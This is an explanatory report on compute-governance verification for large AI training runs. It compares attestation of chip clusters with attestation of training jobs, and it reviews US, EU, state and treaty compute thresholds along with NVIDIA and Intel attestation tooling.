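# Attesting AI training runs: the job or the cluster as the unit

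## What is being attested, and why does the unit matter?

Attestation is a computer security technique in which a device makes a signed statement about itself, or about a computation it has carried out, that a distant party can check. The device signs with a key held in its hardware, which makes the signature hard for the device's owner to forge. Researchers in AI governance want to extend the technique to the training of large AI models. A government that limits how much computation may go into a model needs to know how much a company used, and the company may have reasons to understate the amount.

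That company, or whoever else trains the model, is the developer (several papers call it the "Prover"). The verifier is the party that checks the evidence, which may be a regulator, a treaty body, an auditor or a customer. Before they can agree on a scheme, they have to settle what the signed statement describes. It can describe hardware, meaning particular chips and the links between them, or work, meaning a particular model, its intermediate states during training and the amount of arithmetic used to train it.

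### What a training run consists of

Training adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The chips run the model on a batch of data, calculate how each weight should change to reduce the error, and update the weights, repeating this cycle many thousands of times. A training run is all the computation that produces one set of weights, however the developer schedules it. Its size is usually measured by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), while FLOP/s measures the speed of computation.

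Meta described one such run in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Its largest model, Llama 3 405B, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 GB, ten times the memory of one of the Nvidia H100 chips Meta trained it on. Developers therefore split the weights into shards and place one on each chip. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that the chips update their shards after every cycle, so at any moment each chip holds a current piece of the model. Several proposals for checking training runs rely on this.

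The chips have to exchange data constantly, so the links between them matter as much as the chips. In Meta's cluster, eight chips share a server, connected by Nvidia's fast NVLink. Two servers fill a rack, 192 racks form a pod of 3,072 chips, and eight pods in one building make a cluster of about 24,000. Data travels between servers over an ordinary but very fast network. Meta's engineers kept the heaviest traffic inside the server and let the lighter traffic cross the network. At full scale, they divided each layer's arithmetic among 8 chips and the stack of layers into 16 stages, so 128 chips worked together on one portion of the data. They ran 128 of these groups in parallel, using 16,384 chips in total.

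All of these chips work in step, so a single failure may force the whole job to restart. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, 419 of them unexpected. To limit the lost work, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the training state from which the job can resume. According to *MoFa* (2025), a paper on modelling the performance of such runs, a complete checkpoint holds the weights, the optimizer state (running statistics that the update rule keeps for the weights) and the seeds of the random number generators.

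A program called a scheduler usually picks the chips for a job. SchedMD, the company behind the widely used scheduler Slurm, says that Slurm allocates servers to users for some length of time, starts and monitors work on them, and manages the queue of waiting jobs. A scheduler may also stop a job to free its chips for something else, which engineers call preemption. The job later resumes from a checkpoint, possibly on other servers.

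Cluster operators already track jobs separately from machines. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an operations report on a cluster of 63 eight-chip servers, defines a "session" as a logical unit that spans several servers and carries its checkpoints and optimizer state with it. The operators used 60 servers for training and kept 3 as spares. When certain hardware faults occur, the system isolates the faulty server and moves the session to a spare, so the same session continues on a different set of machines.

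A declared job is computation that the developer or the cloud provider records under one name, and it may be only part of a training run. Meta pre-trained Llama 3 405B in three stages: a long initial stage, a stage with longer texts, and a short final stage in which the learning rate fell to zero. Nothing technical would stop a company from recording those stages as three jobs.

### Attestation in five steps

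The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from an industry body that writes hardware security specifications, plainly describes the procedure. The account below follows that description and adds details from other documents.

1. **Key.** The manufacturer builds a pair of keys into the chip. The private key stays inside the hardware, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for the public key.
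2. **Measurement.** While the chip starts up, code that the manufacturer vouches for computes a hash of the firmware and other software about to run. A hash is a short string derived from data in such a way that any change to the data almost certainly changes the string.
3. **Challenge.** The verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, so that the developer cannot pass off an old report as a new one.
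4. **Signature.** The chip signs the measurements and the nonce together with its private key.
5. **Check.** The verifier traces the certificate back to the manufacturer, tests the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurements with reference values. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes a service that supplies signed reference values, which the company calls "golden" measurements.

Attestation has no effect unless the verifier then acts on the result by granting or refusing access. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the internet engineering community's general description of remote attestation, assigns checking and acting to separate roles, though it notes that one organisation can fill both.

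A chip can report only a narrow set of facts today. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the statements that the company's attestation service can return about a GPU. They include the hardware model, a unique identifier, the driver and firmware versions, whether secure boot is on, whether debugging is off, and whether the measurements match their expected values. An optional entry identifies the chip's connections to the switches that join GPUs. The list has no entry for the model in training, the data or the number of FLOP, so a chip could return the same valid report whether it was idle or part of a very large training run.

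The guarantee also depends on the chip's physical integrity. Shavit writes that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation and firmware checks, but that most such attacks leave damage an inspector would find. His scheme therefore adds inspections of a random sample of chips. These inspections are aimed at states and other well-resourced developers; he thinks remote reports may be enough to deter most others.

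### The two units

Attestation of the physical unit identifies a machine by describing a named set of chips and the links between them. A verifier would gather reports from all the chips and combine them into a statement about the whole machine. Birkholz and colleagues describe this pattern for routers made of several modules, in which a lead module collects evidence from the others and adds its own evidence about the layout.

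With the logical unit, the attestation covers a training job on any hardware and states what was computed and how much. The verifier identifies the job by its model state, its checkpoints and the FLOP it has accumulated. A checkpoint's parent is the checkpoint from which training continued, and a finished model's lineage is the chain of parents linking it to every earlier state. The signing key still sits in a chip, since only hardware can hold a key out of the developer's reach, but the signed statement describes the job instead of the cluster.

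NVIDIA's list of standard claims includes no evidence of the logical kind, but researchers have worked out how to produce some of it. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware takes weight snapshots at random times by copying the shard in the chip's memory and storing a hash of it. The developer keeps a training transcript, a record of the settings, data order and checkpoints needed to repeat the run. The verifier then tests whether the training it records would have produced the snapshots. An inspector also checks each sampled chip's serial number against the verifier's list, so the design uses both the job and the cluster as units.

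*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a working small-scale system that records every update of a model in a signed chain. Each record holds compact fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state before and after the update, and a hash of the data. The system replays a random sample of updates to catch false entries. Liu and Sharma tested it on models of 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times the memory. That overhead is modest, but Llama 3 405B is about 200 times larger than that model. Attestation in the strict sense also requires a key in hardware, whereas this system signs with obfuscated software and assumes that the developer cannot forge its signatures.

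Attesting FLOP totals poses a separate difficulty because, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a chip would need meters for clock cycles or some other sign of activity to report how much work it had done.

### Who would ask

A regulator whose rules take effect at a certain total of FLOP cares about the model and the computation that went into it, and about the chips' serial numbers only as a way to find these out. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that cloud companies could help, because data they already collect would probably let them distinguish large-scale training from other uses and estimate how much compute a customer consumed. But it says that confirming which model or data the customer used is largely impossible without access to confidential code or data.

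A cloud customer about to send valuable weights to rented machines usually starts with the physical question of whether the machines are genuine and run the expected software. The Trusted Computing Group notes that checking the serial number can reassure the customer that the promised machine is doing the work. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026), a draft standard for Microsoft's Azure cloud, covers the further case of a customer who needs proof that the processor, virtual machine and GPUs belong together before releasing any keys.

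A treaty partner's request is the hardest to meet, because it wants to know that a rival state did *not* carry out a forbidden run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two main ways to show this for a given stock of chips. One is to demonstrate that the chips can't do a large run, for instance because the links between small groups of them are too slow. The other is to demonstrate that a large enough share of their chip-hours went to something else. The argument from slow links concerns the physical unit, while the argument from chip-hours needs a register of workloads as well as a list of chips.

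*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the fullest version, compute accounting, in which a developer produces verifiable records of all its workloads and shows that their FLOP add up to the total its data centres could have performed. (*Governing Through the Cloud* uses the same term for the compute consumed by a single workload.) This check depends on an accurate count of the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a developer might mix compliant chips with chips that lack the reporting mechanism in one cluster. Workload records alone would not show what the non-compliant chips did.

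### One run, two records

A single example will serve for comparing the two units. A developer trains a model in one building on 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, for 100 days. The chips achieve 40% of their peak, because they spend part of the time waiting for data and for one another. The total is

10,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 100 days × 86,400 s/day ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

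These are realistic figures. Shavit uses 10^15 FLOP/s for the H100. Meta reported 38 to 43% of peak for Llama 3 405B, and *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling AI infrastructure, cites 46.2% for a run on 6,144 of Google's TPU chips. Meta's compute budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP was also close to the example's total.

Suppose the developer hands over a complete record of each kind, and the job saves one checkpoint a day (real jobs save more often).

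| | Record of the chips | Record of the job |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 10,000, one per chip | 100, one per checkpoint |
| Content of an entry | Serial number, chip model, firmware and driver versions, links to other chips | Hash of the checkpoint, hash of the previous entry, FLOP so far |
| Evidence of the amount of work | Only a ceiling, 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, from peak speed and time | A total, 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, in the last entry |
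| Evidence of the model | None | The full lineage |
| Evidence of the place | The chips, and through them the building | None |

The running total in the job's record is about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP after one day and 1.7 × 10^25 after fifty. Each entry contains the hash of the one before, so a developer who altered the entry for day 30 would also have to alter the seventy that follow, and someone with a copy of the original last entry would notice the change.

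Here the two records cover the same computation, because the 10,000 chips did no other work during the 100 days and no part of the run took place anywhere else. A verifier can trace the serial numbers to one model and the checkpoints to one set of chips. Each record also provides a rough check on the other. A declared total above 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP would exceed what the listed chips could do in the time. A total of 5 × 10^24 would mean that they ran at about 6% of peak, and the verifier would want to know what else they were doing.

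The match depends on the example having one building, a fixed set of chips and no interruption. If a server fails on day 40 and the scheduler brings in a spare, the list of chips changes but the chain of checkpoints continues. If the developer starts a second model on the same chips on day 60, the list stays the same but a new chain begins. The choice of unit matters only in cases like these, where sets of chips and runs no longer match one to one.

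The chips a training job uses can easily differ from the chips in its cluster. Meta trained Llama 3 405B inside one cluster in one building, but it used 8,192 chips in one stage of pre-training and 16,384 in others, so no single list of chips describes the run. A list of the whole cluster would have included some 8,000 chips that the run never used.

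## Which unit do existing rules and proposals use?

Governments have already chosen units for their rules, and some have used both in the same document. Most of these rules set size thresholds, and a company whose model or cluster passes one must file reports or take on extra duties. Model thresholds count FLOP, so a verifier needs evidence about the logical unit (the job), while cluster thresholds count FLOP/s and concern the physical unit.

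### The American order and the rule that followed

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had a threshold of each kind. Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report that too. A cluster was large if it met three conditions:

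- Its machines stood together in a single data centre.
- Networking of over 100 Gbit/s connected them "transitively", meaning that two machines counted as connected if a chain of fast links joined them through other machines.
- Its theoretical maximum speed for AI training was 10^20 operations per second.

The reports also differed in content. A model's developer had to describe its training plans, its security measures, who held the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Reports on a cluster covered its existence, location and computing power.

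A cluster at the threshold, running at 40% of its peak, would complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A cluster half that size would need about 58 days, but no one would have to report the cluster, so the government would depend on the developer's report about the model.

The order also covered foreign customers of American cloud companies, and for them it required a run to meet both tests. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, a cloud company would have to report a training run only if the model needed more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster meeting all three physical conditions. For example, a foreign customer running 10,000 chips for 300 days at 40% of a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each would use 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. The cloud company would not have to report that run, because the cluster would have only a tenth of the required peak capacity.

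In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024). It kept the order's thresholds of 10^26 operations and 10^20 operations per second, raised the networking speed to over 300 Gbit/s and dropped the condition that the machines share a data centre. Two buildings of 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s each, which were separate clusters below the threshold under the order, could therefore have become one reportable cluster of 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s if a fast enough link joined them. But the proposal still required "data center networking" and did not settle whether a link between distant sites would qualify.

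The proposal also changed the logical unit. The order counted the computation used to train a model, while BIS counted the computation in a training run. BIS defined a run as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning, and did not tell companies to add a model's successive runs together. A model pre-trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned with 2 × 10^25 passes the order's threshold, but under the BIS wording a company could argue that it had made two runs, each too small to report. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It had not made the rule final when the order behind it was revoked.

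### The European Union's cumulative count

The EU's AI Act uses the logical unit alone. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The provider, usually the developer, must then assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The provider can try to rebut the presumption but bears the burden of proof.

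Most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025. They do not bind companies, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the AI Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The guidelines treat a model as one thing from the start of its large pre-training run until the end of its use. Any later development by the provider, or by others on its behalf, is part of the same model, both before and after release. Fine-tuning therefore never gives the original provider a new model with a new compute count. Smaller experimental runs before the large one fall outside this lifecycle.

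The FLOP count has a different boundary, because it includes all the computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. If the developer trained on private synthetic data, meaning text or images that another model generated, it must count the computation used to generate them, including samples it threw away. If it merged several models' weights or started from an existing model's weights, the computation behind those weights also counts. A lineage of checkpoints would help a verifier check this part of the rule if it reached back past the start of the pre-training run.

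The European Commission's FLOP count excludes evaluation and red-teaming, exploratory research from which only the staff learn, and the training of auxiliary models that score the main model's answers. It also excludes recomputing intermediate results to save memory and, in distillation, training the parent model whose outputs the new model learns from. The Commission therefore counts the FLOP used to train a parent model if the new model inherits its weights, but not if the new model only learns from its answers.

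Another company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if its modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models above the systemic-risk line and a third of 10^23 FLOP for the rest. The same fine-tuning job can thus be part of the old model or the start of a new provider's duties, depending on who runs it. The guidelines suggest looking at which company controls the weights, and neither a list of chips nor a chain of checkpoints contains that information.

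The 10^25 threshold seems to have survived 2026 so far. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) cited a press report of an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* describes the amendments that took effect in July 2026, which mainly postponed deadlines for high-risk systems, and mentions no change to the presumption. It dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, apparently a mistake for 2025, since the European Commission (2025) still offered the 2025 edition on its website in late August 2026. The Commission has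 been able to enforce the rules since 2 August. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the transparency of frontier AI developers, also uses the logical unit. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. This closes the gap in the BIS wording. The law applies only to developers that have used, or intend to use, that much computation themselves, so it does not cover a company that lightly fine-tunes another firm's model.

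New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version passed in 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and also models distilled from them at a cost above $5 million. Later amendments brought the act close to California's law, apparently including the rule that computation used for fine-tuning is added to that of the original run. Neither state sets a threshold for clusters.

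### Proposals for treaties

In 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as an extinction risk, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It uses both units, with much lower thresholds. States would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips (two of Meta's eight-chip servers) and keep it in a declared facility open to monitoring. The treaty would also forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP.

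The low cluster threshold helps enforce the limit on runs, which the American cluster rule could not do. At 40% of peak performance, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a forbidden run on a single unregistered cluster would be very slow. A developer could still try to spread a run across many small clusters at different sites.

An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence and strategy, considers a milder bargain between the United States and China. Each would declare in advance any training run that uses more than an agreed amount of computation on "covered chips", and an undeclared run above that threshold would break the agreement. Development could otherwise continue, because the aim is to warn the other side. The unit of declaration is the run, but the rule applies only to certain types of chip, so a verifier would have to identify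 both the run and the chips it used. The article presents this as a demanding test case and doesn't set a figure for the threshold. It assumes that both governments want warning, and acknowledges that a country expecting a decisive lead would have little reason to join.

### The example run under each rule

The example run used a total of 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 chips in one building. Each chip is roughly equal to an H100, and together they have a peak of 10^19 FLOP/s. The table assumes that their network is faster than 300 Gbit/s.

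| Rule | Unit | Threshold | Does the example trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, models (revoked) | Logical | Over 10^26 operations | No, 35% of the figure |
| Executive Order 14110, clusters (revoked) | Physical | 10^20 FLOP/s in one data centre, over 100 Gbit/s | No, 10% of the speed |
| Executive Order 14110, foreign cloud customers (revoked) | Both | Both tests above | No |
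| BIS proposal, runs | Logical | Over 10^26 operations | No |
| BIS proposal, clusters | Physical | Over 10^20 FLOP/s, over 300 Gbit/s | No |
| EU AI Act | Logical | Over 10^25 FLOP, cumulative | Yes, on day 29 |
| EU guidelines, modified models | Logical | Over a third of the original's FLOP, by another company | Only if another company adds about 1.2 × 10^25 |
| California SB 53 | Logical | Over 10^26, with later fine-tuning | No |
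| New York RAISE Act | Logical | Over 10^26 | No |
| Scher and colleagues, clusters | Physical | Over 16 H100-equivalents | Yes, 625 times over |
| Scher and colleagues, runs | Logical | Ban above 10^24 FLOP | Yes, on day 3 |
| War on the Rocks | Logical, on covered chips | No figure | Depends on the figure and the chips |

The developer would notify the EU about this run before it began, because the European Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before pre-training starts and to notify it within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP. California's law could apply later if the developer spent about 190 more days on reinforcement learning with the same chips. Pre-training and reinforcement learning would then pass 10^26 FLOP together, although neither would alone.

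None of the American cluster rules would have covered the cluster of about 24,000 H100s that Meta used to train Llama 3 405B. At the Commission's figure of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s per H100, a cluster would need about 101,000 of them to reach the 10^20 FLOP/s threshold, and Meta's had roughly a quarter of that number.

### What the rules require as evidence

The rules set precise quantities, but most leave the company to supply the proof. Under the BIS proposal in the Federal Register, a company would email BIS each quarter with a list of the runs and clusters above the thresholds that it planned for the next six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. BIS had to ask about security, ownership of the weights, and test results, but it did not have to ask for logs or measurements of the operations performed. The Defense Production Act, the law behind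 the proposal, does allow the government to inspect a company's records and premises.

The EU comes closer to a standard of evidence. A notification must state the estimated FLOP to two significant figures and explain how the provider arrived at the estimate. The provider may use any method that it judges accurate to within 30%, and must document its assumptions. One permitted method is the multiplication used for the example run. Attestation of the physical unit could confirm the number and type of chips, but the provider would still supply the percentage of peak speed they reached. Because of the 30% margin, a provider near the threshold could honestly estimate 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model whose true total was 1.1 × 10^25.

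War on the Rocks goes further and proposes tamper-evident records of chip use. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and request access to a site if the evidence suggested a breach. The article says governments might resist this because the records could reveal how often a laboratory experiments, or how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power. It cites as a precedent the 1963 test-ban talks, in which the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt that government was willing to accept, rather than seismology.

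The EU's compute total depends on the purpose of each computation, so even perfect measurement on the chips would not produce it. A chip that counted its own operations would include evaluations and recomputed results, which the Commission excludes, and would miss the compute used to generate synthetic data on other machines, which the Commission includes. Suppose the chips performed 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP on a model, of which 2 × 10^24 went to safety tests. The legal total would be 9 × 10^24, below the 10^25 threshold, but a verifier could confirm that only with a trustworthy record of which jobs were tests.

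## How would a set of chips and links be attested?

Cluster thresholds depend on the number of chips, their speed and how quickly they can exchange data. To get signed evidence of these, a verifier would combine reports from single chips into a statement about a server, then a rack, then a whole cluster. NVIDIA's products already support the first step, but support for the later steps is much less complete.

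### One GPU

NVIDIA says that attesting a GPU proves the chip is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. Intel (2026), which runs its own verification service, publishes a sample result for a Blackwell GPU, the generation after the H100. Its entries are much the same as those in NVIDIA's list of claims.

A GPU gets its programs and data from the server's main processor, the CPU, so Intel considers a GPU's report incomplete on its own. It recommends "composite" attestation, which covers the GPU together with a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts so that the server's operator can't read it. Intel's service checks the CPU's evidence, forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's service, and returns one signed token covering both.

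The two companies built this for customers who want to keep their data and models private from a cloud operator. A regulator or treaty partner has a different problem, because the developer may both own the servers and run the software on them. The verifier also has to trust the manufacturers. Intel offers a way to check GPU reports without calling NVIDIA's attestation service, but the software still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. A Chinese inspector checking an American data centre would therefore rely on an American company to define what counts as a sound chip.

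### A server with eight GPUs

A server with several GPUs is an example of what Birkholz and colleagues call a composite device, one whose trustworthiness depends on checking all its parts. NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes how the company's tool does this for H100 servers:

1. The tool counts the GPUs and the NVSwitches, the chips that pass data between GPUs over NVLink, and checks that each is in the right security mode.
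2. It collects a signed report from every GPU and has the reports checked, either on the server or by NVIDIA's remote service.
3. If the GPUs pass, it does the same for the switches.
4. If the switches pass too, it runs a topology check to see whether the devices are connected in the expected configuration.
5. It marks the GPUs as ready for work and prints the results.

NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* follows this procedure on a server with eight GPUs and four switches. The tool generates one nonce for the GPUs and another for the switches, and reports success at every stage.

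Only the topology check covers the links. A verifier could compare the optional entry about switches in each GPU's report with a matching entry from the switch. If each of the eight GPUs connects to each of the four switches, there should be 32 GPU-switch pairs, each reported from both ends. If a GPU's report included a fifth switch, a device would be missing from the list. If a link were reported from only one end, the verifier would have a reason to inspect the server.

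A remote verifier could not rely on the printed results, because the tool runs on the server being checked and generates its own nonces. The verifier would need to send its own nonces, obtain the signed reports and repeat the topology check itself.

In multi-GPU mode, H100 servers leave traffic between the GPUs unencrypted to improve performance, according to NVIDIA. The newer B200 and B300 servers can encrypt that traffic across up to eight GPUs, according to a later NVIDIA article. This encryption should make it harder to insert an unlisted device between two chips.

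Intel's service also accepts at most eight GPUs per request. It returns an overall pass or fail and a result for each GPU. A verifier would need 1,250 requests to check the example cluster of 10,000 chips, and none of the 1,250 tokens it received would show that one server was connected to another.

### A whole rack

NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 GPUs in one rack over NVLink, so the rack is the natural physical unit for this system. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* explains how to attest its switch trays, the shelves that hold the NVSwitch chips. Small security chips sign hashes of the firmware on the tray's two switch chips, its CPU and other components. A management controller, a small separate computer on the tray, collects these signed reports and passes them to the verifier. The controller can't forge reports because the security chips hold the signing keys, but it could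 leave one out, so the verifier needs to know how many to expect.

The verifier can supply a nonce with its request. If it doesn't, the controller generates one, and the verifier has no proof that the report is fresh. A separate security chip signs the measurements of the tray's operating system bootloader and some startup settings. The verifier can't get these through the management controller and has to collect them over another connection.

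All the signed items are firmware, bootloaders and settings. None of them records which GPU is connected to each switch port, so valid reports from every tray would still not show how the rack's GPUs and switches are connected.

*Deployment Guide for Confidential Computing* (Nertney, 2026) lists the configurations NVIDIA supported in April 2026. They include single Hopper and Blackwell GPUs and multi-GPU servers with either generation, but no rack system. Super Protocol (2026), a confidential computing company, lists Grace Blackwell racks under a new mode called "Confidential Bare Metal". In this mode, the customer has to build and secure the host operating system and all the other software. This mode is a weak basis for verification if the customer is the developer being examined.

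NVIDIA makes a stronger claim for the next generation, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. In its announcement of full production, NVIDIA describes a trusted environment that covers the whole rack, with hardware-level attestation "to ensure the system is tamper-proof". That claim is somewhat too strong, because attestation reveals some kinds of tampering but doesn't prevent them.

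The company's engineers were more cautious in June 2026. In the abstract of a conference talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026) called it a challenge to attest "dozens of GPUs, CPUs, and NVSwitches as a unified trusted system". They mentioned a multi-node solution but said the industry still has to work out how to bind separate components together to prevent relay and substitution attacks. In a relay attack, a machine forwards the verifier's challenge to a genuine chip somewhere else and returns that chip's valid answer as its own. Checking each chip separately would not expose this, because every signature is valid. In a substitution attack, someone replaces the component the verifier expects with a different one.

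### Links between servers

The BIS proposal defined a cluster partly by whether its network was faster than 300 Gbit/s, so a verifier enforcing such a rule would need evidence about the cables and switches between servers. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* says that several of the company's network cards can now attest their hardware and firmware, which would help establish what equipment each server contains. To attest a link, however, a card would also have to sign the identity of the device it was connected to and the speed of the connection. In a large cluster, most data passes through several switches between servers, and each switch would have to do the same.

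| Hardware | What a verifier can obtain in late 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU | Signed identity, firmware and driver state, combined with the CPU's evidence in one token | What the GPU computed |
| Server with eight H100s | Reports from each GPU and switch, and a topology check | Connections to other servers |
| GB200 rack | Reports from the components of each switch tray | A map of the links; rack support in NVIDIA's April guide |
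| Vera Rubin rack | A trusted environment for the whole rack, according to NVIDIA | An agreed way to bind the parts together |
| Network between servers | Reports from some network cards on their own state | Signed evidence of cables and speeds |

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel et al., 2024) lists as an open question how attestation would work for disaggregated or mixed hardware. In a disaggregated system, processors, memory and accelerators sit in separate boxes, and the operator combines them over a network as needed. No fixed machine can then serve as the composite device, and the right list of parts may change between jobs. Mixed hardware comes from different manufacturers or generations, each with its own keys, reference values and checking software.

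Intel's composite token shows that two companies can combine their evidence when they cooperate. But the C version of Intel's software returns an error if even one GPU in the system is an unsupported type. Nertney and Gilson also report inconsistent implementations across the industry and gaps in the standards for attestation policy, so the question was still at least partly open in mid-2026.

### Recording the traffic instead

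*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, 2026) proposes recording all data entering or leaving the data centre, so that a verifier would not need to query the chips. The physical boundary is the building's outside connection, and the evidence is a set of hashes of the traffic that crossed it.

The proposed "Secure Gateway Device" would sit on every link between the data centre and the outside world. It rewrites parts of each packet's header where the developer could hide a message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry a signal. It then hashes the contents. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the developer keeps the contents. Later, the verifier picks a hash and the developer must send the matching contents to a secure facility, which repeats the computation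 and checks that it gets the same result.

The two sides do not need a processor that both trust. Passive optical splitters copy the light in the fibres, so each side can see what the other's equipment sends without being able to interfere. Some header fields need random values for security, and whoever chose those values could hide a message in them. Each side therefore commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two numbers.

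Nobody has built the device, so the paper's costs are estimates. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a smaller sum for parts. For storage, they assume 100,000 H100-generation GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens (the word fragments in which language models write) per second, and pessimistically assume that the device hashes every token separately. In a year the verifier would store about 200 petabytes of hashes and the developer about 1,260 petabytes of traffic, which would need roughly €22.5 million of hard drives. They put this at under 1% of the cost of such a data centre, and hashing larger blocks would reduce it greatly. But if a single hash covered a month of traffic, the facility would have to repeat a month of work to check it.

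The required speed is also unproven. The example data centre would send out about 320 Gbit/s (40 GB per second), while the team's Python simulation handled only 39 Mbit/s. The paper argues that specialised hardware would close this gap, and cites earlier devices that rewrote traffic at 100 Gbit/s.

The developer could still smuggle information out in the model's answers. Repeating a computation doesn't always give the same output, so the facility has to tolerate small differences, and a developer could use them to encode about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs running at full capacity, that is about 40 Mbit/s, enough to send out the 810 GB of weights in a model like Llama 3 405B in less than two days. Cankaya and colleagues regard this as the largest remaining leak and suggest making the computation exactly repeatable. They also assume that someone is guarding the building against other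 leaks, such as radio signals or signals sent through the power lines.

The proposal is designed for data centres that answer customers' requests, and a verifier would learn less from it about training. A training cluster may exchange little with the outside world for weeks except incoming data and outgoing weights. The traffic record would help to detect a finished model leaving the cluster, but the paper acknowledges that the device would not directly stop hidden work inside. Cankaya and colleagues suggest adding taps to the internal network to capture the data that chips exchange during a computation.

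One advantage of this approach over a list of chips is that replacing a GPU doesn't affect the boundary. For the same reason, the record doesn't show how many GPUs are inside, so a verifier who wanted to know whether the declared work accounted for the whole data centre would still need to establish its capacity separately.

### What a list of chips proves

A complete set of device reports would show which chips responded, their model numbers and what firmware they were running. The verifier could use the model numbers to work out the most the chips could compute and compare that maximum with a legal threshold, without seeing any of the developer's code or data.

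The links determine whether the chips could use that capacity to train one model. Suppose the developer has 1,250 eight-GPU servers. With a fast network, they can complete the example run of 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. If each server can only work alone, it would take about 340 years. The reports from the GPUs and their switches would be the same in both cases, so the verifier would need inspections or evidence about the network to tell them apart.

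Combining the reports does not show what the chips computed, because no individual report records it. That evidence has to come from the model.

### When the list goes out of date

The verifier's nonce shows that a report is recent, but the report only describes the chip at the moment of signing, and the hardware in a large cluster changes often. Cankaya and colleagues use Meta's figures from the Llama 3 run to estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, the example run of 24 million GPU-hours would have about 480 failures in 100 days. If one in ten led engineers to replace a board, the list of chips would change about every two days.

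Each replacement GPU has its own key and identifier, so the original list would include a chip that no longer responded and omit the one that replaced it. The removed chip might be repaired and installed in another cluster, where it would give a valid report. A verifier who collected the two clusters' reports a month apart would then count it twice.

The operator can also change the links through software. Super Protocol says Blackwell servers with NVLink can run protected groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. An operator could therefore split an eight-GPU server into two groups of four, and a check would still return the same eight identifiers. Nertney's guide describes a command that lets the server's administrator switch a GPU's confidential computing mode on or off. NVIDIA's procedure for H100 servers checks the hardware before work starts, but doesn't include a step for repeating the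 checks later.

A verifier could request new reports at random times, so that the developer could not prepare for them. But with frequent checks, even rare errors would be expensive. The Trusted Computing Group says that AI supercomputers with hundreds of racks have almost no slack, and that one false failure can condemn hardware worth millions. If one report in a thousand falsely failed, daily checks of 10,000 chips would produce ten false alarms a day, or 1,000 over the run.

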